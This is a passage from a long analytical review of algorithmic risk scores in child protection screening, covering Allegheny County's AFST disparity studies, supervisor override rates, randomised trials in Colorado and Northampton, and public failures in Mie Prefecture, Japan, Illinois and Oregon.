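Using the score alone, with a cut-off of 15, would have screened in 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff who saw the score actually screened in 61.8 percent of Black children and 52.8 percent of white children, a gap of 9 points. The researchers chose 15 because it marked the start of the tool's "high" range and would have produced a similar number of investigations overall. That cut-off gives nearly the largest racial gap of any between 10 and 20, but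 the workers' decisions produced a smaller gap than the score alone at every cut-off the researchers tried.

Staff departed from the hypothetical policy in both directions and for both groups. They closed referrals for 22.3 percent of all Black children and 17.6 percent of all white children despite scores of 15 or higher, and investigated 13.1 percent and 19.5 percent, respectively, despite scores below 15. The paper prints 29.5 percent for the last figure, but its totals imply 19.5. Overall, staff screened in 2,403 fewer Black children and 407 more white children than they would have by following the score alone.

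The researchers showed these results to screeners and supervisors in July 2021 and asked what might explain them. Six screeners and three supervisors said the AFST scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services and too low if they had little. Because Black families have more of this contact on average, staff who discounted it would have narrowed the racial gap even if they never considered race. One supervisor described the smaller gap as "not the intention, just the outcome". Four screeners and three supervisors said they didn't base decisions on a family's race.

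Five screeners considered race to some extent because they thought the people who reported families might be biased. One described a 15-year-old boy who needed nine root canals and whose dentist had been trying for five years to get him to come in. The screener thought the dentist had failed to report the boy because the boy was white.

Staff also disagreed with low scores. In one referral, a mother had allegedly stopped giving her daughter prescribed mental health medicine, and there had been a similar report before. The low-risk protocol applied, so the default was to close the referral. The screener thought the allegation was too serious for that and said they would override the default. This screener described the override as their own decision, although a supervisor would have to make it final.

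These interviews make the workers' explanation plausible, but the staff were speaking in 2021 about decisions made from 2016 to 2018 with an earlier version of the model. Cheng and colleagues also found that the score predicted its target outcomes better than staff did. Workers who reduced the gap may have predicted those outcomes less accurately, though they were mostly trying to judge something else.

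A supervisor can explain why she closed the referral of a particular Black family with a score of 18, but nobody chose the 9-point gap, which results from thousands of such decisions by many people. The supervisor who called the gap an outcome rather than an intention was probably right.

### Decisions before and after the tool

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, instead examine whether the racial gap shrank after the county introduced the tool. They consider a policy without human involvement purely theoretical because the county never designed the AFST to work that way.

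The study used referrals from 2010 to 2020 and a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in decisions about Black children with the change for white children. Before the tool launched, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The tool reduced this gap by an estimated 31 percent overall and an estimated 48 percent among referrals with the same risk score. The gap in removals from home within three months of the referral also fell by about 1.7 percentage points.

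The researchers also checked their results for removals using referrals that the law requires the county to investigate whatever the score. The tool could not affect the screening of these referrals, so the researchers compared them with the others to account for wider changes in how the county treated Black and white families. The results were similar.

Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose in the paper that they helped build the AFST. The county did not commission the analysis, but readers may reasonably want confirmation from people with no stake in the tool.

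The two comparisons can both be right, as the gaps in screen-in rates show.

| Study | Before the tool | Staff with the tool | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | 9 points | 9 points | 15 points |
| Cheng and colleagues | 11.3 points | 9 points | 20 points |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 11 points | 31 percent smaller | Not part of the comparison |

The disparity in decisions made by staff with the tool was much smaller than the score alone would have produced, but only somewhat smaller than before the launch, or no smaller at all. The first comparison shows how much workers affected the results, and the second shows how much the tool affected workers. In Cheng and colleagues' figures, the disparity after the launch is much closer to that of the earlier human decisions than to that of the score, which suggests that staff continued to make many decisions largely in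 their own way.

The studies' estimates of the size of the change differ partly because they cover different periods. Fogliato and colleagues' data end in December 2017, when the fault was still hiding most of the mandatory flags. Rittenhouse and colleagues include two more years, some of them under Version 2. Large families also have more weight in Cheng and colleagues' results, because that study counts each child while the other two count referrals.

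Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the racial gap narrowed mainly among high-risk referrals, where the default was to screen in, probably in part because the default led staff to investigate more white families. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that investigations of qualifying referrals rose for both groups after the launch, and slightly more sharply for white children. On this evidence, part of the reduction came from supervisors accepting defaults, whereas the reduction that Cheng and colleagues found came from staff rejecting scores. A county that wants a smaller racial gap therefore can't assume that either more or fewer overrides would achieve it.

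The fault could also mislead anyone who studied race using only the displayed scores. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, staff appeared 3.5 percentage points more likely to screen in a Black family than a white family with the same displayed score. The difference almost vanished once the study accounted for whether each score was too high or too low, because white families' scores were more often too high. Adjusting for the details of the referral had a similar effect. There could still be bias in the system, since some of those details may have come from a biased caller or an earlier biased decision.

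The county also wanted screeners to become more consistent with each other. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the size of racial gaps varied less from worker to worker after the tool's launch, and suggest that the tool may have helped. They measured only racial gaps, so their finding does not conflict with the persistent difference between senior and junior screeners in how often they investigate.

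An impact evaluation that the county commissioned from Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince also found a smaller racial gap in screening. As Cheng and colleagues summarise it, decisions to screen in referrals for investigation became more accurate after the tool's launch, but decisions to screen them out may have become slightly less accurate, and racial differences in accuracy may have grown.

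### How often supervisors overrode the flag

Published figures for the share of mandatory screen-ins that staff screened out range from 21 to 39 percent. All of them concern Version 1.

| Period | Source and what it counts | Screened out |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to December 2017 | De-Arteaga and colleagues: referrals that displayed the flag | 34% |
| December 2016 to July 2018 | *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*: 1,494 referrals that displayed the flag | 37% |
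| December 2016 to November 2018 | The county's own figure for automatic screen-ins | 39% |
| August 2016 to May 2018 | Cheng and colleagues: children with a removal score of 18 or more | 21% |

The lowest figure, from Cheng and colleagues, is probably the least useful as an override rate. They counted children rather than referrals, and because they used corrected scores, they appear to have included many children whose referral never displayed the flag. A supervisor who closed one of those referrals had no default to override. The other three figures are fairly close. The small rise from 34 to 39 percent doesn't establish a trend, because the periods overlap and the studies excluded different cases, but it does suggest that supervisors did not become much more compliant during the first two years.

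An override rate for Version 2 would not be directly comparable with these rates. Version 2's age limit removed the default for households with only older teenagers. Supervisors had often overridden the flags for those households, so the override rate could have fallen even if supervisors made decisions the same way as before. Repairing the fault made the default apply to many more referrals, so each supervisor would have had many more justifications to write even if supervisors still overrode the same share.

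De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures imply that before the tool existed, when there was no score to override, staff screened out 42 percent of the referrals that would later have qualified for the flag. After the launch, supervisors screened out 34 percent of the referrals that displayed the flag. The two groups are not identical, but the comparison suggests that many overrides were decisions the office would also have made in 2015, with a written justification added.

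### What a high or low rate can mean

Supervisors at a hotline might override 40 percent of high-risk defaults because they are confident in their own judgement and have good reasons in each case. They might also do so because the tool is so poor that anyone paying attention would often reject it, or because the agency barely enforces its rule and they treat the default as a suggestion. Only in the first case would the overrides be much evidence that supervisors feel ownership of the decision, and even then a supervisor may be following the office's habits without thinking much about the family.

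In the Allegheny records, wrong inputs can't explain most overrides of the flag, because only 41 of the 932 flags that staff saw in Fogliato and colleagues' sample resulted from them. The model could still have been a poor guide, since it predicted removal from home and many staff were looking for immediate danger. Judgement probably played a large part, because staff distinguished well between referrals with the same displayed score. Weak enforcement is harder to assess, but staff put referrals aside without running the tool in late 2017, which suggests that the rules around the score were not strictly enforced in this period.

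A low override rate is just as ambiguous. Supervisors may agree with the score, or they may disagree but comply because they feel pressure, as some told Kawakami and colleagues. They may also comply to avoid the extra writing an override requires.

The repair of the fault shows how agreement with the score can rise for reasons unrelated to pressure. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that, while the fault lasted, each extra point on the displayed score was associated with a rise of about 0.6 percentage points in the chance of a screen-in. After February 2019, the rise was about 1.9 percentage points in an equivalent model. Once corrected, the displayed score matched the family histories that staff had been reading all along, and Version 2 also took account of the allegation, as screeners did. These changes could have roughly tripled the association even if every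 screener had continued to decide exactly as before, so the increase alone does not show that staff had come to trust the tool or had given in to it.

Outcomes are of limited help in judging overrides. If a supervisor accepts the default, an investigator visits and either finds a reason to offer services or doesn't. If she overrides it, nobody visits, and the county learns more only if a new report arrives or the child comes to serious harm. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that screeners, after making a recommendation, did not normally hear what happened to the family. Both unnecessary and justified overrides may therefore go unnoticed for years.

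Another approach is to compare referrals just above the threshold with those just below it. If a score of 18 led to many more investigations than a score of 17, the default would be the likely cause. Fogliato and colleagues decided against the usual version of this method because the model uses information in discrete steps, such as whether a parent has a certain kind of record, so a family that scores 18 may differ in some important way from one that scores 17.

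A researcher could learn more by using the county's records to compare the risk and safety ratings screeners give before seeing the score with the recommendations they make afterwards. The most interesting referrals would be those that a screener rated as low-risk and safe, then recommended for investigation after seeing a high score. Some of these screeners will have felt obliged to follow the score, while others will have gone back to the file and found something they had missed. A researcher would have to ask them soon afterwards to find out which.

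## Randomised trials of risk scores in team screening

Records of decisions made with a score don't show what staff would have decided about the same families without one. A randomised trial gives better evidence of this, because chance determines which scores staff can see. *Better Together?*, by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, reports the most detailed trial of this kind. It took place in a large Colorado county where teams screen referrals much as they do in Douglas County, but its teams saw the score earlier in the discussion.

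### How the trial worked

The county has urban, suburban and rural areas, and its population is 92 percent white. It investigates about 30 percent of referrals, compared with a national average of 50 percent. Three or four teams meet each weekday morning to review new referrals. Each team has about six members, including at least one supervisor. About 170 workers took part during the trial.

The trial ran from 1 November 2020 to 29 March 2022, and the main analysis covers 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. When a household first came up, the software randomly assigned it to have its scores shown or hidden. The household kept that assignment if someone reported it again during the trial. The same team could therefore see a score for one household and none for the next. Workers knew about the trial.

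Keeping families in one group proved difficult. When the tool's developers changed the procedure in March 2021 after a coding error, they accidentally began assigning children with no listed mother individually instead of with their siblings. If any sibling was assigned to the group with visible scores, the team saw the scores for all of them. Three such siblings therefore had a one-in-eight chance of all their scores being hidden, instead of one in two. Grimon and Mills adjusted for the number of siblings and excluded 238 children whose original assignment the software had overwritten.

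In a typical meeting, one member looked up the family's records while another typed notes into a shared document. After someone read the full allegation aloud, a worker, usually the supervisor, opened the tool and read out the scores unless they were hidden. The team then deliberated until it reached a unanimous decision. The score had more opportunity to shape the discussion in the trial county than in Douglas County, where teams made a preliminary decision before they saw it.

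Like the AFST, the tool predicted removal on a 20-point scale, but it relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. A child with a score of 20 had a 48 percent chance of removal, compared with 14 percent for a child with a score of 15.

Managers encouraged teams to consult the score but did not require or monitor its use. The training included examples in which the score should not determine whether the team investigates. For example, state law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no history with the agency. A family with a long history may score high, but the team should not investigate if the new allegation doesn't amount to abuse or neglect. Teams wrote down a score in at least 73 percent of cases where one was available.

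### A surprising result that the researchers withdrew

Teams investigated about 30 percent of children whether or not they could see the scores. In one analysis, the difference was 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of about 3.5 points either way. When scores were hidden, high-scoring families were only somewhat more likely than others to be investigated, and showing the scores changed this very little. Teams often gave more weight to the caller's current concerns than to the family's history.

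An earlier draft, circulated as *The Impact of Algorithmic Tools on Child Protection*, had reported that teams that could see the scores seemed less likely than teams that could not see them to investigate high-scoring families, and more likely to investigate low-scoring ones. Workers might have been reacting against the tool, or a high score might have reassured them that someone already knew about the family.

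Grimon and Mills have since withdrawn this finding as a "misleading statistical anomaly". The effect was small and only marginally significant (p = 0.098), and it depended on 544 children whose referrals went to an overflow group. According to the meeting notes, workers in that group never consulted the tool, so access to the scores could not have affected their decisions. Any difference between the children assigned to visible and hidden scores was presumably due to chance. The pattern disappeared once the researchers excluded these children, so the trial is not evidence that workers defied the score.

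### Fewer injuries, but a smaller estimate

Showing teams the scores seems to have made children safer, although teams investigated the same share of families with or without the scores. The researchers matched the children to statewide hospital records and combined several kinds of visit into a "harm index", including emergency visits, injuries, and diagnoses of maltreatment. They had registered a list of outcomes before the trial, but not a way of combining them.

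The estimates have changed between versions of the paper. The ranges below are 90 percent confidence intervals.

| | January 2025 version | February 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the hospital analysis | 3,431 referred in the trial's first year | All 4,681 |
| Change in harm index, in standard deviations | −0.061 (about −0.110 to −0.012) | −0.050 (−0.091 to −0.009) |
| Change in injury visits per child | −0.060 (about −0.099 to −0.021) | −0.034 (−0.065 to −0.003) |
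| The same change as a percentage | −29% | −21% |

The researchers limited the hospital analysis to the first year to allow time for injuries to appear, and because teams could see every family's score once the trial had ended. They had not planned this limit in advance. The smaller estimate, from the full sample, is probably safer to cite because it avoids a choice made after the fact. The abstract of *Better Together?* on EconPapers, an index of economics papers, still gives the 29 percent figure.

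Even the smaller estimate is uncertain. The fall in injury visits has a p-value of 0.068, above the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers counted whether a child had any visit of each kind, instead of the number of visits, they could no longer distinguish the effect on the harm index from zero. They also found no clear change in new referrals or removals from home. The largest relative improvement was among the one percent of children with the most harm, but that group contained only about 20 children.

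Two checks support the interpretation that the tool reduced harm. Visits for cancer, which screening decisions should not affect, did not change detectably. Children also did not benefit when a team looked for a score that should have been available but couldn't find it. The evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, and it comes from one county.

### How the decisions may have changed

Teams could have investigated different families without changing how often they investigated families with a given score. Suppose ten families score 18. A team that can't see the scores investigates three of them, and a team that can see the scores investigates a different set of three. The investigation rate at that score is 30 percent for both teams, but more children would be safe if the second team chose families in greater danger.

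The January 2025 analysis supports this account. Among children whose referrals the teams closed, later harm was 0.074 standard deviations lower when the team could see the scores, with a range of about 0.010 to 0.138. This suggests that teams with the scores were better at recognising which families didn't need a visit. When the team had access to the scores, investigators also found injuries in about 11 percent of the children they visited, compared with 6 percent when it did not. The investigators themselves did not routinely see the scores.

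Grimon and Mills think the score gave teams a quick summary of a family's history and let them focus on what the score left out. To test this, they searched the meeting notes for certain words. Mentions of siblings or custody rose by 4.1 percentage points from 59 percent, and words about timing, such as whether a concern was new or urgent, rose by 4.3 points from 65 percent.

This is fairly thin evidence of a change in reasoning. The list of timing words includes "now" and "last", which can appear in almost any discussion. A team that reads out a separate score for each child also has an obvious reason to mention siblings. The explanation fits the results, but the notes are not enough to establish it. Discussions did not become noticeably longer, so extra deliberation time is unlikely to explain the results.

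The researchers also express their explanation mathematically. A worker's impression of a family, *m*, equals the family's true risk *r* plus an error *ε*. Her best estimate of the risk is then (1 − γ)α + γm, where α is the average risk among families. The weight γ is the variance of *r* divided by the combined variance of *r* and *ε*, so it measures how far differences in her impressions reflect real differences between families.

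Suppose the average risk is 10 and her impression of one family is 18. If her errors vary as much as true risk does, γ is one half and her best estimate is 14. If the tool halves the variance of her errors, γ rises to two thirds and her estimate to about 15.3, because she now gives more weight to what she has learned about this family and less to the average.

On this account, the score makes a worker's judgement more reliable instead of replacing it. But the model assumes that the tool reduces the worker's errors. It offers only a possible explanation of the trial's results, and the researchers did not measure whether workers felt more confident in their judgement.

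### Black children with low scores

When scores were hidden, Black children were 20 percentage points more likely than other children to be the subject of an investigation. Showing the scores reduced this gap by an estimated 13 points, but the margin of error included no reduction. The reduction was largest among children with below-median scores, for whom the gap was 43 points when scores were hidden and nearly disappeared when they were shown.

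The sample included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. The result also depends on how the researchers measured risk and race. The reduction was not statistically significant in the preregistered analysis, which used the full 20-point scale rather than dividing it at the median.

After talking to workers, Grimon and Mills suggested that a low score may have given workers the confidence to close referrals they would otherwise have investigated. If so, workers did move towards the score for these referrals. A worker in that position may feel that the score confirmed what she already thought, or that it gave her permission to act on it. If she needed that permission, she would probably find it harder to defend the decision as her own.

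The claim that the tool halved disparities in harm is also uncertain. The estimated gaps narrowed by 55 to 82 percent for Black children, Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families, but none of these reductions was statistically significant on its own.

### Whether a default would have added anything

The trial county had no rule like Allegheny's high-risk protocol. To estimate what such a rule might achieve, the researchers looked at high-scoring children whose referrals the teams had closed. Among children with a score of 20, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the scores had been hidden and about 0.1 above when they had been visible (p = 0.070 for the difference).

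A mandatory screen-in might therefore have helped when teams could not see the scores. When they could see them, teams seem to have found most of the children in danger without a mandate, so adding one would have led to many more investigations for little benefit.

The researchers also estimated what would happen if the 30 percent of children with the highest scores were investigated, with no team judgement involved. They couldn't observe how children would have fared under this policy, so they assumed, in its favour, that any child outside that 30 percent whom a team had investigated would have been no worse off without the investigation. Even so, the policy did no better than teams with access to the score, although the estimates were too imprecise to show that the teams did better. The policy would also have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children.

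These calculations can't predict how workers would behave under an actual default, because they use decisions that teams made when they were free to ignore the score. If the system had already entered a screen-in, a team might spend less time on the family and miss the details that now help it close the right referrals. It might also argue harder, knowing that someone would have to justify an override.

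### Trials in Douglas and Northampton counties

The score's effect on decisions may depend on who sees it and what they have to decide. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman wrote a 2022 paper on the Douglas County trial, which assigned access to the scores by team and day rather than by family. If a neighbour reported a family and a teacher later reported the same family, the team might see a score only the second time. This design can test how a score affects a particular decision, but it is less suitable for following children over time, because many of them would have had decisions made both with and without a score.

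*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a trial in Northampton County that covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors received a score alongside the standard case records. The results differed from those in Colorado. Access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children with the highest predicted risk, with little change for those at lower risk. Later maltreatment referrals fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities.

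In Northampton, showing the score moved decisions in the direction it indicated. The contrast with Colorado could be due to the type of decision, since the Colorado teams were deciding whether to investigate and the Northampton supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny. It could also be due to the requirement that the Colorado teams agree unanimously, or to differences between the counties or the models. The Northampton result doesn't establish that supervisors deferred to the score, because a high score may have prompted a supervisor to read a file more closely and find her own reasons to arrange services.

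### Influence without obedience

A score influences a decision if the workers would have decided differently without it. They follow the score if it is their reason for doing what it suggests. Suppose a team would have investigated a family on the allegation alone, but a high score of 19 leads someone to ask about custody. The team learns that the children now live with their grandmother and closes the referral. The score changed the decision, but the team did the opposite of what a high score suggests. In an agency that counts overrides, the team would appear to have acted independently of the tool.

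Agreement with the score doesn't reliably show that it influenced the team either, because the team might have investigated anyway. So a manager who tries to raise agreement rates may not be making the tool more useful.

A team can reasonably call a decision its own even if a score influenced it. In one referral from the trial, three children had scores of 8, 2 and 1. The team noted that the family had already used a crisis centre and that the allegation did not meet the criteria for an investigation, and it closed the referral with an offer of voluntary services. The low scores may have made this decision easier, but the team's recorded reasons were about the family and the law.

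The trial measures the score's influence only as an average over thousands of children, so it can't show which decisions the score changed. The Douglas County caseworker who said that a score didn't change what she thought may have been right, but her team could still have discussed the family differently because of the score.

Workers in the trial county probably found it easier to use the score without feeling bound by it because they had helped design the tool and knew what information it used. The agency also deliberately left out the current allegation, which Grimon and Mills believe reminded workers that their own expertise mattered. Allegheny County's first version left it out too, but staff there asked for it to be added, perhaps because a high score could set a default, which gave them more reason to worry about what the model was missing.

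These trials randomised whether staff could see a score, but none tested rules for using it, such as a default decision, a requirement to write down reasons for disagreeing, or review by a supervisor. A county could test a default by entering a screen-in for a random half of the families above a threshold and leaving the decision open for the rest. This would be the most direct way to measure how much the high-risk protocol itself affects supervisors.

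Outcomes such as hospital visits and foster care placements also can't measure who felt responsible for a decision, because a child may be equally safe whether the team regards the decision as its own or the tool's. The Colorado design would have suited this question, because the same workers made some decisions with scores and others without them. Researchers could have asked each worker about responsibility after both kinds of referral and compared the answers.

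## Who answered when decisions or tools failed

When a child dies or an agency abandons a tool, officials have to explain in public who decided what and how much the score counted, which research trials and databases don't record. But public cases are a skewed sample, because nobody holds an inquiry when a supervisor closes a high-scoring referral and turns out to be right. Officials speaking after a death also have lawyers, employers and relatives in mind, so their statements show how an agency assigns responsibility but are only weak evidence of how the people who made the decision felt.

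### A death in Mie Prefecture

On 26 May 2023, a four-year-old girl died in hospital in Tsu, Mie Prefecture, Japan. A month later, police arrested her mother on suspicion of inflicting the fatal injuries. In February 2022, the girl's nursery had reported bruises on her cheeks and ears to the child guidance centre, the prefectural office that handles abuse reports. The centre could have taken her into temporary custody, which normally lasts up to two months, but left her at home.

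The Japan Times (2023) reported that the prefecture had made this decision "based on an artificial intelligence assessment". In the Fox News report *Girl dies from abuse after AI system computed she was likely safe*, Aitken (2023) wrote that Japanese police had admitted letting AI influence the decision. Other coverage emphasised the system's figure of 39 percent for the girl.

Kishimoto and Kudo (岸本 and 工藤, 2025) give a different order of events in *児童虐待評価AIをめぐる報道を振り返っておく*, a University of Osaka study of the coverage. Staff decided against custody because the bruises were too slight to establish abuse and the mother seemed willing to accept guidance. They got the 39 percent figure from the system the next day. The figure stayed the same for more than a year because the centre did not manage to meet the family again.

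The figure was also easy to misread. It meant that staff had taken the child into custody in 39 percent of similar past cases, and was neither the probability of abuse nor a recommendation. Those past decisions depended partly on things other than danger, such as space. Kishimoto and Kudo point out that Japanese centres often can't take a child because their custody facilities are full, and Mie's two had 35 places between them. A low figure could therefore partly reflect a shortage of beds.

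Staff's own answers may also have lowered the figure. The system finds similar cases using the prefecture's risk assessment form, and the official review found that staff had ticked "no" for items they had not checked. If those answers went into the system, it compared the girl with children who had fewer known risks than she did. The 39 percent would then partly reflect the same hasty assessment that it might have helped staff correct.

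### What officials said about the 39 percent

At a press conference in July 2023, Governor Katsuyuki Ichimi said that "the AI figures are only for reference", as Aitken reported. He added that no particular percentage decides whether a child goes into custody and that several people should make the final decision together. He also said that AI was playing a large role because the centres had more inexperienced staff. That is hard to reconcile with his first statement, since an inexperienced caseworker who relies heavily on a figure is using it for more than reference.

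The head of the child guidance centre said that a specialist had felt that 39 percent was about right, given what the centre knew in February 2022. This remark suggests that the centre would have made the same decision even if it had seen the figure a day earlier. Screeners in Allegheny County similarly valued a score that matched what they already thought.

The prefecture's review committee (三重県児童虐待死亡事例等検証委員会, 2024) concluded that staff had hardly used the AI analysis when they decided against custody. Login records contained no sign that the caseworker or any superior had looked at the result that day. The way the centre ran the system usually delayed results until the next day, and staff mainly used their tablets to share photographs and records. AiCAN, which supplies the system, responded that its software was designed to show results immediately.

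This is good evidence against the early press accounts. It does not show whether anyone looked at the figure later and found it reassuring, because the committee described the logins only for the day of the decision and did not discuss the 39 percent.

### What the review blamed

The committee consisted of a law professor, a lawyer, a child psychiatrist, a school social work supervisor and the head of a non-profit organisation. It met 15 times in private. Following national guidance, it said its purpose was to prevent further deaths and not to hold individuals responsible. Its report therefore can't show whether the caseworker felt the decision was hers, or whether her managers treated it as hers.

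Most of the committee's criticism concerns ordinary casework. Under national guidance, staff should have visited the child and checked that she was safe. Instead, they first went to the mother to ask about the bruises, spoke to her only at the front door, and never inspected the bed and toy box where the injuries had supposedly happened. The mother had given birth at home without medical care and left the baby at a hospital's baby hatch, so staff expected someone very different from the cooperative woman they met. The committee thought this contrast had made them too ready to believe that all was well.

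Before it began work on risk assessment, the Mie child guidance centre (三重県児童相談センター) had adopted a policy meant to prevent this kind of mistake, which it described in *三重県におけるAIを活用した児童虐待支援システムの導入について*. Staff were to put a child's safety above the centre's relationship with the parents and give up the idea that the centre must never be wrong. They could take a child into custody even if this later proved unnecessary, but it was unacceptable to let a child die because they lacked certainty. In 2022, staff still left the girl at home, partly because they could not be sure.

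The failures continued for more than a year. The caseworker changed in April 2022 and plans for a home visit lapsed. The girl stopped attending nursery in July. The nursery asked the centre to intervene in August and again in December. The centre kept receiving reports from a contractor who visited the nursery, but nobody from the centre went to see her. On 17 May 2023, the centre realised it had not seen her for about ten months, and eight days later her mother called an ambulance.

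The review committee came closest to addressing ownership when it concluded that the city of Tsu's child abuse unit had left the response to the prefectural centre and had failed to regard the danger as its own concern. The centre had relied on the nursery and the contractor to watch the girl. These are the committee's judgements about organisations, and no member of staff is quoted as saying the case felt like someone else's. Still, the agencies in this case seem to have treated one another, rather than a computer, as responsible.

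Kishimoto and Kudo argue that the press made the AI a scapegoat and drew attention away from human responsibility. That seems right for the February 2022 decision, but no individual answered for that decision even after the story was corrected. The committee attributed the later inaction partly to staff transfers, poor training and weak support for new caseworkers, so the prefecture as a whole had to respond.

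In its plan to prevent a recurrence (三重県, *再発防止策の実行について*), Mie Prefecture promised to see children in person and to reassess the risk when a family's circumstances changed. Checks on children at home who were not attending school or nursery would become monthly instead of quarterly. A later plan (三重県, *「子どもを虐待から守る条例に基づく推進計画」最終案*) describes an amended child protection ordinance, in force since July 2025, which followed a review of a death in a case known to a child guidance centre. The prefecture must now report to its assembly every year on how it is carrying out the measures.

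The committee also recommended that staff record objective reasons whenever they leave a child at home after an abuse report. It considered the AI underused and called for better software, more training and a change in staff attitudes. According to Kishimoto and Kudo, the prefecture's measures later included making sure that staff check the AI's risk assessment. So a death in which staff had apparently ignored the score led to a stronger duty to check it. In a similar case today, the caseworker would probably have to look at the 39 percent figure before deciding. If she left the child at home and the child died, she could cite the figure in her defence, although it only describes what her colleagues did in the past.

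### Japan's national tool

The Japanese government was developing a separate tool for child guidance centres nationwide, at a cost of about 1 billion yen. Staff would answer 91 questions about a child and family, and the tool would return scores from 0 to 100 for the need for custody and the likelihood of further abuse. The developers trained it on about 5,000 records. An official would still make the final decision.

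Before releasing the tool, the Children and Families Agency had centres in ten local authorities try it on 100 past cases. Senior staff then gave their opinion of each custody score.

| Senior staff's view of the custody score | Cases out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Too low | 41 |
| Too high | 13 |
| Range too wide to be useful | 8 |
| No such objection | 38 |

Staff objected that the form was too long but still left out important facts. One official told the press that it left out weight loss. Staff could record that a child was injured, but not how seriously.

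The test measured whether the tool agreed with experienced managers, who may have been wrong in some of the 62 disputed cases. In Allegheny County, screeners complained that when they disagreed with a score, the tool's maintainers explained why the screeners were mistaken, whereas in Japan disagreement counted against the tool. Neither approach establishes who was right about the children, but workers are likely to feel more responsible for decisions if their agency treats their objections as evidence.

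The agency concluded that staff probably wouldn't use the tool and that it could lead them to make wrong decisions. It published this conclusion in December 2024, and a Yomiuri newspaper report made it widely known in March 2025. The agency had postponed the release, as the trade publication MLex's *Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse* also reported, although many people thought the project was dead. The agency plans to develop a tool that learns from written case notes instead of ticked boxes. In the meantime, it has funded software to transcribe and summarise interviews and phone calls.

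The agency assumed that a wrong score could mislead the official who was supposed to correct it, so it did not treat the official's final say as enough protection.

Kishimoto and Kudo suggest that agencies agree before launch on the conditions under which they will stop using a tool. They argue that Japanese officials find it hard to end projects because the administration is presumed not to make mistakes, and cancelling a project can damage the career of the person in charge. Agreeing in advance would let that person stop a failing tool without seeming to admit a personal error. It would also make clear that managers are responsible for whether a tool is fit to use, and caseworkers only for how they use it.

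### A flood of alerts in Illinois

The Illinois Department of Children and Family Services learned that its tool was unreliable only after staff had started using it. Rapid Safety Feedback scored children named in abuse reports for their risk of death or serious injury over the next two years. In December 2017, Jackson and Marx reported in the Chicago Tribune that the system had given more than 4,100 children a probability of 90 percent or higher, including 369 at 100 percent. Yet the software gave little warning about several children whose deaths made headlines. The department's director, Beverly Walker, ended the programme, saying it did not seem to be predicting much.

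Taken literally, the scores meant that about 3,700 of those children would be killed or badly hurt within two years. A caseworker might reasonably doubt that, but she would still have to decide what to do about each alert. Suppose she has 20 families, with alerts for six of them, and can visit only two today. The records for the other four now describe a child as almost certain to come to serious harm and show that the caseworker did not visit. If one of those children is injured, an investigator will see an ignored warning, even if the same warning was wrong for the other five families.

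The alerts also don't help her choose, because all six appear to be emergencies. She has to rely on what she knows about the families, as she would have without the tool, but she is now more exposed to blame if she chooses badly. Because the tool has missed deaths, she also can't safely neglect the 14 families without an alert. A tool like this can leave the whole decision to the worker and give her more to answer for.

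Walker publicly blamed the software, which partly spared the caseworkers. This was easier for her because her predecessor had introduced the programme. Her statement was about whether the tool worked, and it didn't settle how the department should judge a caseworker who had set aside an alert while the tool was still in use.

### Oregon changes its method

Oregon's hotline staff had used a screening algorithm, partly inspired by the AFST, since 2018. In May 2022, the state's Department of Human Services emailed them that they would stop using it at the end of June. Ho and Burke of the Associated Press reported that the department wanted to reduce disparities in which families it investigated. A spokesman said the algorithm would no longer be necessary because it did not fit the new screening process, but he would not give details of the disparities.

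Oregon's department replaced a score calculated from stored records with Structured Decision Making forms, whose result depends on the screener's own answers. This gives screeners more influence over the result and makes it easier to trace a mistake to a particular person's answer. They may still not feel that the decision is theirs. Ashley, an investigator in Bosk's study, used the same kind of forms and still said that the computer decided.

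The department cited fairness to families and compatibility with the new process as its reasons for the change. It did not claim that screeners had followed the algorithm too closely or used it badly. A parent the state had investigated in 2020 could learn from the announcement that the department now preferred another method, but not whether a score had contributed to the investigation of her family.

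### Complaints and a federal inquiry in Allegheny County

Families have raised the same problem in Allegheny County. In January 2023, Ho and Burke reported that lawyers in the US Justice Department's Civil Rights Division were examining the AFST after complaints that it could discriminate against people with disabilities. Two months later, the Associated Press described a couple with developmental disabilities whose baby daughter had gone into foster care. The couple wondered whether the tool had singled them out because of their disabilities. Neither the complaints nor the scrutiny amounts to a finding that the county broke the law. It is unclear whether the inquiry is still open.

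The county generally answers critics by saying that people make the decisions, which is a fairly strong reply to the claim that an algorithm takes children from their parents. For the couple's daughter to enter foster care, a caseworker had to investigate and a court had to agree, and neither would have known the score.

It does less to explain why the county investigated a family in the first place. Whoever is responsible for that decision should be able to see what influenced it and explain it, and the family should have some way to challenge it. The county's arrangements divide these abilities among different people.

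| | Can see the score | Can contest it | Can explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener | Yes, unless a protocol applies | Can report an error or recommend against it | Only in general terms |
| Supervisor | Yes, unless a protocol applies | Can override a default | Only in general terms |
| Caseworker | No | No | No |
| Parent | No | No, but can dispute the allegation | No |
| Judge | No | No, but can reject the county's case | No |
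| The tool's maintainers | Yes | Can correct the model | Yes |

Only the people who maintain the tool can fully explain a score, and they don't make the decisions about the family. A parent who suspects that her disability raised the score can't dispute it because she hasn't seen it, and her caseworker can't tell her whether she is right. Her lawyer can't ask the judge to disregard the score because neither the lawyer nor the judge has seen it.

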